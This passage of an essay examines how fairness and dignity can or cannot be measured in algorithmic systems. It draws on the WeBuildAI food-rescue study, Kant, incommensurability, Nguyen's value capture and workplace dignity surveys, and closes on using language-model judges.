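Because fairness criteria conflict, somebody has to choose between them, and measurement can make the choice clearer. In the grocery example, plan 3 is worse for everyone than plan 2, so it appeals only to someone who values equal waits even when they benefit nobody. The remaining question is whether to make three customers wait 15 minutes longer so that a fourth can wait 20 minutes less. People may still disagree about that, but they know what they would be giving up.

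*A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide to Selecting Context-Appropriate Fairness* (2024) argues that ambiguity shouldn't stop people from using fairness metrics, and offers a guide to choosing one. It says the guide may be too prescriptive in some cases and warns against applying a notion of fairness in another culture without asking its members. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", but still uses statistics to work out which defendants would get harsher penalties.

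Metrics can also reveal unfairness that nobody intended or noticed. The decline in two Washington ZIP codes didn't show in the citywide delivery figures until someone broke them down by area. People don't need to agree on a complete theory of fairness to see that such a gap needs explaining. Because an optimiser exploits whatever its formula omits, a fairness metric is safer as a prompt to investigate than as a target.

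### Letting people vote on the weights

If no formula is neutral, the people affected could choose which one to use. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) tried this in *WeBuildAI* with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that sends surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as food pantries. Dispatchers matched each donation to a recipient by hand, often choosing whichever was convenient, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations.

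The researchers recruited 23 participants from among the charity's staff, food donors, volunteer drivers and recipient organisations. The method worked as follows.

1. Each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of possible recipients, which differed in factors such as travel time, local poverty and how recently they had received food.
2. Software learned from these answers how much weight the participant gave each factor. Participants could also write their own scoring rule and choose whichever model represented them better.
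3. For each donation, everyone's model ranked the possible recipients. With ten options, the top one got nine points, the next got eight, and so on. This is known as the Borda rule.
4. The software added up the points and showed the leading twelve options to a dispatcher, who made the final decision.

Lee and colleagues tested the algorithm on 1,760 past donations. The Gini index, which is 0 when every organisation gets the same number of donations and 100 when one gets them all, fell from 68 to 42. More food went to poorer areas, and the median trip shortened from 6.15 to 5.5 miles. The algorithm could improve both equity and trip length because the dispatchers had been far from the best possible result on either. The two can still conflict when there is less room to improve. The test couldn't show how volunteers and organisations would respond to the new matches.

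Staff also learned from the process that they had been applying different priorities, and that some volunteers cared less about travel time than staff had assumed. All the participants said that including several groups made the algorithm seem fairer. But one volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing how little weight its staff gave to poverty and access to food.

Participants also decided how much each group's vote should count. On average they gave staff 46%, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Because only three staff took part, each staff member's model counted about five times as much as each recipient organisation's. Nearly everyone wanted staff to have the most influence because staff knew the whole operation, but different weights could have produced a different algorithm.

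In the grocery example, the winning plan depends on how votes are weighted. Suppose customers rank the plans by their own waiting times, and the Borda rule turns those rankings into points. If every customer has one vote, plan 1 wins, with six points to plan 2's five for every four customers. If the two areas have equal voting power, plan 2 wins by three points to two. Voting gives people influence over the formula, but somebody must first decide what would make the vote fair.

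The way researchers ask people about fairness can also change their answers. One staff member gave priority to income and poverty when she wrote a scoring rule, but to travel time and the date of the last donation when she compared pairs of organisations. She chose the model based on her comparisons because she thought those factors mattered most in practice. Lee and colleagues suggest that writing rules encouraged idealism, while comparing cases reminded people of practical constraints.

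Participation also takes time. The project lasted a year, and only 15 participants completed all the individual sessions. Researchers instead used theory and experiments to choose the algorithm for a later platform, described in *Automating Food Drop* (2024), that matches rejected truckloads of food with food banks. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) warns that participatory projects lack shared principles and accountability, so a company could consult a few people about a minor setting and call the result participatory.

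The people who ate the food did not take part in WeBuildAI. The charity had no contact details for them, and the researchers thought these people would know too little about how the charity moved food to judge the effects on everyone involved. Staff at the recipient organisations represented them instead. Lee and colleagues planned to include the people who ate the food in a later version, with training and targeted recruitment.

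## Whether a metric can capture dignity

An employer can treat all its workers equally badly. If a warehouse makes everyone ask permission to use the toilet, a comparison between groups will show no gap, but the workers may reasonably call the rule degrading. Their complaint is about dignity, which is even harder to quantify than fairness because it may not come in amounts at all.

### Price and standing

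In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant divides things into those with a price and those with a dignity. "What has a price can be replaced by something else as its equivalent," he writes in the translation reproduced in *Kant on Morality and Dignity* (2010), while what has dignity has no equivalent. A broken scanner has a price because another scanner can replace it. Kant holds that human beings have dignity, a worth the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as "distinctive and incomparable".

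In a passage McManus quotes in *Kant's Theory of Human Dignity*, Kant says that whatever serves general human needs has a market price, and he includes skill and diligence at work. On this view an employer may pay wages, even by the item, but may not treat a picker as a replaceable part, for example by accepting a steady number of serious back injuries because new staff are easy to hire.

Bader argues in *The dignity of humanity* that it is somewhat misleading to speak of humanity's *value*, and that *status* is the better word. The difference matters for optimisation because, if dignity were a value to increase, an employer might be right to humiliate one worker to spare two others. As a status, dignity instead limits what anyone may do to each of the three. Some philosophers, such as Stephen Darwall, also describe dignity as a standing to make demands of other people and hold them to account.

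If dignity is a status that everyone has equally, a humiliated warehouse picker has as much of it as the manager who humiliates her. A score of each person's dignity would then never vary, so there would be nothing for it to measure. A useful metric would have to measure how far other people respect that status, which does vary.

### Goods without a common scale

Some philosophers doubt that respect can share a scale with wages or delivery times. They call such goods incommensurable, a word with two main meanings. In the weaker sense, people can rank two things but can't say how much better one is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives the example of someone who finds oatmeal clearly better than cereal for breakfast. In the stronger sense, which the legal philosopher Joseph Raz used, people can't rank the two things because neither is better and they aren't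 equally good.

A courier might have two job offers. One pays $22 an hour, and software tracks every pause. The other pays $20, and the dispatcher trusts the couriers to manage their own time. She understands both jobs and can't say that either is better. If they were exactly equal, another ten cents an hour would make the first job better, but she still can't say which is better after that raise.

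Raz would say that the two jobs can't be ranked. Ruth Chang thinks they may still be comparable. She proposes a further relation, parity, in which two items are comparable even though neither is better and they aren't equally good. Carlson tries to make this relation precise in *Parity Defined in Terms of Betterness*. Chang sorts out the many meanings of "incommensurability" in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* (2013).

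One of Chang's arguments uses small changes. The tracked job would clearly be worse than the other if it paid $5 an hour. If its pay then rose ten cents at a time, it is hard to believe that any single raise could make the jobs incomparable, so they should still be comparable at $22. Critics answer that the same kind of reasoning leads to the false conclusion that no number of grains makes a heap, and that the courier's case may simply be vague.

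Whoever is right, no weighted sum can reproduce the courier's judgement. Suppose software scores each job as its hourly wage plus a bonus for trust. If the bonus is exactly $2, the jobs tie, and an extra ten cents breaks the tie. With any other bonus, one job already scores higher.

This means that maximising a single total can't faithfully represent her values, but measurement is still possible. A company can record how often its software tracks couriers, or ask them whether the dispatcher trusts them. Software could also discard any job that is worse than another on both pay and trust, then let the courier choose from the rest.

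Elizabeth Anderson takes the objection further by arguing that goods differ in *how* people should value them as well as in how much. A company can properly value a van by using it, but it should value a person by respecting them. A manager who puts a price on humiliating a worker is therefore making a mistake, however high the price. This is a good reason not to let companies pay to avoid treating people with respect. The argument is less useful when a manager has $10,000 to spend on either a quieter break room or privacy screens and has to compare them somehow.

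### How and why someone is treated

A metric that records only outcomes doesn't distinguish a fair draw for shifts from favouritism, or respectful treatment from disrespect. Suppose a delivery platform closes two couriers' accounts on the same evidence. One courier gets an automatic message and no chance to answer. A manager phones the other and listens to his side before reaching the same decision.

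Motives also matter to dignity. The scanner records the same reassignment whether a supervisor moves a woman to lighter goods because she reported a sore shoulder or because he assumes that women can't lift.

A company can record some of how it treats the courier, such as whether it gave him a reason and whether anyone read his reply. Motives are harder to establish, but courts and colleagues regularly judge them from evidence.

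Setting a target for respectful acts does more damage than setting one for delivery times. A parcel delivered to earn a bonus is still delivered, but an apology that a manager makes to meet a quota is worth much less, because the reason for an apology is part of what makes it one. So a target can make respectful acts less valuable even if the count is accurate and nobody cheats. The relational argument rules out outcome measures as a complete account of respect, and it is a strong reason not to maximise counts of respectful acts.

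Some of what a courier is owed, however, doesn't depend on whether the manager sincerely cares about him. He would probably rather have a grudging hearing from someone who can restore his account than warm sympathy from someone who can't.

### What counting changes

Commensuration is sociologists' term for converting different qualities into amounts of a single quantity. Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder discuss it in *Islands of Qualities in an Ocean of Quantification* (Ossandón, Espeland and Sauder, 2021), along with reactivity, the way people respond to being ranked. The worry is that a common scale changes what people notice and care about.

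*Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) summarises Espeland and Sauder's study of what happened after the magazine *US News & World Report* began to rank American law schools. Before the rankings, some schools prepared students for corporate work, while others concentrated on research or on helping poor communities nearby. Applicants had to think about which kind of education they wanted. The rankings gave the most weight to new students' grades and test scores and to graduates' employment. Schools that pursued other aims fell down the list, then lost donations and applicants, and most eventually gave up their distinctive missions.

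Some schools also encouraged people with little chance of admission to apply, because rejecting more applicants improved their scores. Rothfeld (2026) reports this in *A Philosopher's Case for Living Playfully Without Keeping Score*, citing Nguyen's 2026 book *The Score*.

An older example from the historian Theodore Porter, which Nguyen also uses, shows why large organisations accept these losses. People in England once measured land in hides. A hide was enough land to support an average family, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor soil. A king who gave each soldier a hide would enable them all to feed a family, whereas some would go hungry if he gave them ten acres each. But only people who knew the local soil and weather could say how big a hide was, while a distant official could record acres without that knowledge.

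A pick rate, like an acre, is a standard unit that leaves out local conditions. A hundred items an hour counts the same in every warehouse, whether the items are paperbacks or bags of cat litter. A supervisor may know what a decent hour's work is with heavy goods on a hot day, but head office can't compare such judgements across fifty sites.

Local judgement is also risky because it lets a supervisor go easy on friends. Timmermans and Epstein point out in *World of Standards* (2022) that people often approve of standards but dislike standardisation, although each usually implies the other. A standard half-hour break gives the newest worker a rest that the supervisor's friends may already have been getting.

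Commensuration is a claim about what tends to happen, so it doesn't rule out measurement or maximisation. It does weaken a common defence of metrics, that an indicator need not equal the value it stands for. The defence is correct, but people may forget the difference. According to the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, whose work Nguyen cites, the United Nations published its Human Development Index with a long report explaining that the ranking grossly oversimplified the quality of life. Governments largely ignored the report and became very concerned about their rank, even though no reward depended on it.

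### When the number becomes the aim

In what Nguyen calls value capture, an institution offers a person a simplified version of their rich or half-formed values, and the person lets that version dominate their decisions without adapting it. He describes John and Shelley, who wouldn't go to the opera with friends on a holiday because it involved too few steps for their Fitbits. He doubts they ever consciously decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship.

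Nguyen describes a partial form of value capture in which people describe their values as they always did but use a metric to apply them. A warehouse manager may be captured in this way if he sincerely says he wants his staff to feel respected but judges each week by its pick rate. A picker who hurries only to keep her job hasn't been captured, since she would ignore the rate if she could.

Nguyen objects to value capture mainly because people do better with values that suit their own circumstances. When he took up rock climbing, he tried to advance up the standard scale of difficulty and was miserable. He was much happier once he started looking for elegant climbs. An institution's metric is hard to adjust in this way because it has to mean the same thing to strangers in different places. A more carefully designed metric would have to meet the same requirement, so it would have much the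 same fault.

Letting people write their own metric only partly helps. In an example that Nguyen says he has slightly fictionalised, humanities staff at his university agreed on their own goals, which were to seek 5% more teaching posts and to raise the representation of people of colour by 20%. He would also have liked to hire people who did creative work, but nobody had a way to track creativity over the years, so the staff left it out. A works council that wrote a single measure of respect for forty warehouses would face the same problem.

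Nguyen thinks shared targets are often worth their drawbacks for climate change or vaccination, but much less so for music or family life. He compares this selective use to federalism, in which a country sets some laws nationally and leaves others to states or towns. For dignity at work, a national law could guarantee a break, while each site decided how to talk respectfully with a worker about a bad week.

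Nguyen's critics disagree about what makes institutional numbers oppressive. In *The Score*, Nguyen asks why scoring systems are liberating in games but stifling in institutions. Part of the answer, as Rothfeld relates it, is that players adopt a game's goal for a while to enjoy the process, whereas institutional metrics keep spreading into new areas of life and are presented as the truth. Martin (2026), in *Book Review*, objects that Nguyen defines scoring systems too broadly. Martin thinks metrics aren't really scoring systems, although people often treat them as if they were. Someone who realises this can ignore some metrics, but Martin admits that his low opinion of school grades won't persuade a college to admit his son.

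In *Only One Company Makes the Game Monopoly*, Recht (2026) prefers an explanation from the anthropologist David Graeber. Games and bureaucracies are both supposed to have clear rules that apply to everyone, but a bureaucracy ultimately enforces its rules by force. People with power therefore don't need to understand those below them, who must constantly guess what the powerful will do.

Graeber's explanation fits a picker better than value capture does. She has to study the rate whether or not she cares about it, while her manager can fire her without learning why she was slow. She would probably gain more from a right to respond than from a subtler metric. Value capture better describes the manager, or someone who joined X to talk to friends and now mainly wants followers.

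Ridge (2021) raises a different objection in *The Value of Value Capture*. For someone with a drinking problem, a simple rule can do more good than rich and subtle values because it replaces those values. Someone who counts sober days can't justify a drink on the grounds that tonight is special. Ridge extends the point to any situation where deciding case by case leaves a person worse off than following a policy.

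Nguyen says that value capture isn't always wrong. He also exempts people who use a metric as a tool, check it against what they want, and drop it if it doesn't serve that purpose. His argument therefore allows measurement and some uses of targets. It is mainly a warning to the people who choose and read the metrics.

### Limits instead of totals

Managers can face the kind of temptation that Ridge describes, except that the harm falls on someone else. On a busy Friday there is usually a plausible reason to cut one person's break short, so a manager who decides case by case may cut many breaks short. With a fixed rule, the manager doesn't decide each case.

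Dignity can enter an optimisation problem as a constraint, such as a minimum rating for each person. For example, 20 workers at a depot might rate how respectfully managers treat them, from 0 to 10. Under one policy, everyone gives a 7, for a total of 140. Under another, managers entertain the team by mocking its slowest member. He gives a 0 and the other 19 give an 8, for a total of 152. Software that maximises the total would choose the second policy, but requiring every rating to be at least 5 would rule it out.

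The constraint can be a rule that doesn't involve a rating. A warehouse might guarantee every worker 30 minutes of uninterrupted rest in a ten-hour shift. The EU's rule that only a human may close a courier's account works the same way, and a platform could add a hearing beforehand. The software can then optimise everything else within those limits. Such rules come closer to Bader's idea of a status, because better treatment of one person doesn't excuse breaking the rule for another.

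A planner can still calculate how much output the company gives up by keeping the rule. At 100 picks an hour, a 30-minute break means 50 fewer picks. That number doesn't measure the value of dignity, and it doesn't entitle the company to break the rule to gain those picks.

Setting the rule still involves trade-offs. A 40-minute break would mean forgoing about 67 picks, but it might be kinder. Kant's idea of dignity can explain why workers aren't machines to run without stopping, but it doesn't determine whether they need 30 minutes or 40. People have to settle that through negotiation, law and evidence about fatigue.

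Companies can also meet a constraint while doing little to serve its purpose. If the break room is a six-minute walk away, a 30-minute break that starts and ends at the shelves leaves 18 minutes of rest. A hearing can be a two-minute call in which the manager reads from a script. Better definitions help, such as counting the break from when the worker sits down, but someone has to notice the problem first. A constraint still has one advantage over a target, because the software isn't rewarded for pushing the number further once it meets the limit.

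### Looking for violations

Surveys can find problems that no rule anticipated. In 2019, Brian Thomas and Kristen Lucas published a Workplace Dignity Scale, a survey about employees' treatment at work, including experiences of indignity. A scale like this can be useful without defining dignity completely. If an employee reports that a manager regularly humiliates them, the company has reason to investigate.

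Averaging the answers is riskier. Statisticians usually assume that an indicator reflects an underlying quantity, as a thermometer reading reflects a fever. George Bohrnstedt observed, in a talk summarised in the National Academies' *Measurement in the Social Sciences*, that indicators often determine the thing they are supposed to reflect. Being free to use the toilet without asking is part of respectful treatment, not just a symptom of it, so a high score elsewhere doesn't make up for its absence. If a worker rates four aspects of her job at 5 out of 5 and that one at 1, her average is 4.2, which looks healthy and obscures the low rating the company needs to know about.

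In a survey of how workers are treated, low scores are stronger evidence than high ones. Workers may give high scores because their managers treat them well, because they fear that someone will trace their answers back to them, or because years of being shouted at have made it seem normal. If managers' bonuses depend on the survey, they have a reason to pressure staff to give high scores, which makes those scores even weaker evidence.

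Using several measures limits these problems. A company could compare the survey with break records, complaints, and interviews by someone outside the workers' chain of command. If survey scores rise while breaks get shorter, the company should find out why. A manager can more easily pressure staff into giving good ratings than fake all four measures.

Written comments add what a fixed questionnaire leaves out. Nguyen makes a similar point about teaching, where written feedback can discuss originality with one student and clarity with another without ranking the two students on a common scale. Reading 500 comments at two minutes each takes almost 17 hours. One site could manage that, but a head office with fifty sites would be tempted to ask for a summary score instead.

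Nguyen also worries that people use metrics to avoid responsibility for decisions about values. In Porchlight Books' *Objectivity Laundering*, he compares these people to a bureaucrat who hides behind an apparently objective number. A company could make this harder by requiring managers to explain in their own words why they did or didn't act on a survey result.

### Richer descriptions of values

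AI systems that learn from institutional records can miss what those records leave out. The University of Utah, where Nguyen teaches, gives the example of software that predicts students' success. If it optimises for the graduation rate, it doesn't capture whether students have become more curious or creative. In *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*, Farrell and Fourcade (2023) describe machine learning as an "engine of classification", like traditional bureaucracy, although it sorts people and things very differently.

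Some researchers want to give AI systems fuller accounts of what people value. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences leave out much of the content of human values. They would judge a system by standards that suit its social role and that the people it affects could agree on. Researchers at the Meaning Alignment Institute use a language model to interview people about what they pay attention to when making difficult choices. They turn the answers into short descriptions of values, and other people judge which description is wiser in a particular situation.

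A delivery platform could learn a lot from interviewing a courier that it could not learn from his acceptance rate, however heavily it weighted that metric. Its records might show that he accepts 92% of the orders it offers. An interview might reveal that he accepts them because he is afraid to refuse, and that when the app changes his route, he wants to know why and to be able to report that a bridge is closed.

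Such descriptions should reduce the harm caused by omissions, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem depends on. But a system still has to choose between actions, and someone or something must judge which one fits the description better. If engineers use a language model as the judge and train the system to choose actions the model rates highly, the model's ratings become the proxy.

Suppose the platform generates 1,000 versions of a message that tells a courier he has lost his account, and sends the one that the judge scores as most respectful. If the judge's scores give slightly too much weight to a gentle tone, the winning message may be extremely gentle and say almost nothing about the evidence. With only three versions, the same flaw would matter much less. Using more judges would help only if they didn't share the flaw, and models trained on similar text may well share it.

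Goodhart's law therefore now applies to the evaluator, but using a language model in that role has some benefits. The model can take account of details that a fixed score ignores, and it can produce written reasons that a courier can dispute, which a bare rating of 4.2 doesn't offer. A platform could also use the model to flag suspicious cases for people to examine and never train any system to score well on its evaluations, which would keep the optimisation pressure low.

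Scale is still a problem, because a platform that uses one model to define respect for couriers in Naples and Suzhou may apply the same interpretation in both cities, however subtle the model's description is. Local couriers could write their own descriptions, but the platform would then find it harder to compare cities, just as the king's officials would have found it harder to compare hides.

More accurate software doesn't resolve the relational argument either. Suppose an AI system reviews every closed account and makes fewer mistakes than human managers. Some couriers would be satisfied with a quick, correct decision, but others would still want a person to hear them and take responsibility for it, particularly if they are about to lose their income. A platform could serve both groups by letting the software restore accounts immediately and sending every appeal it would reject to a person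 who can overrule it.
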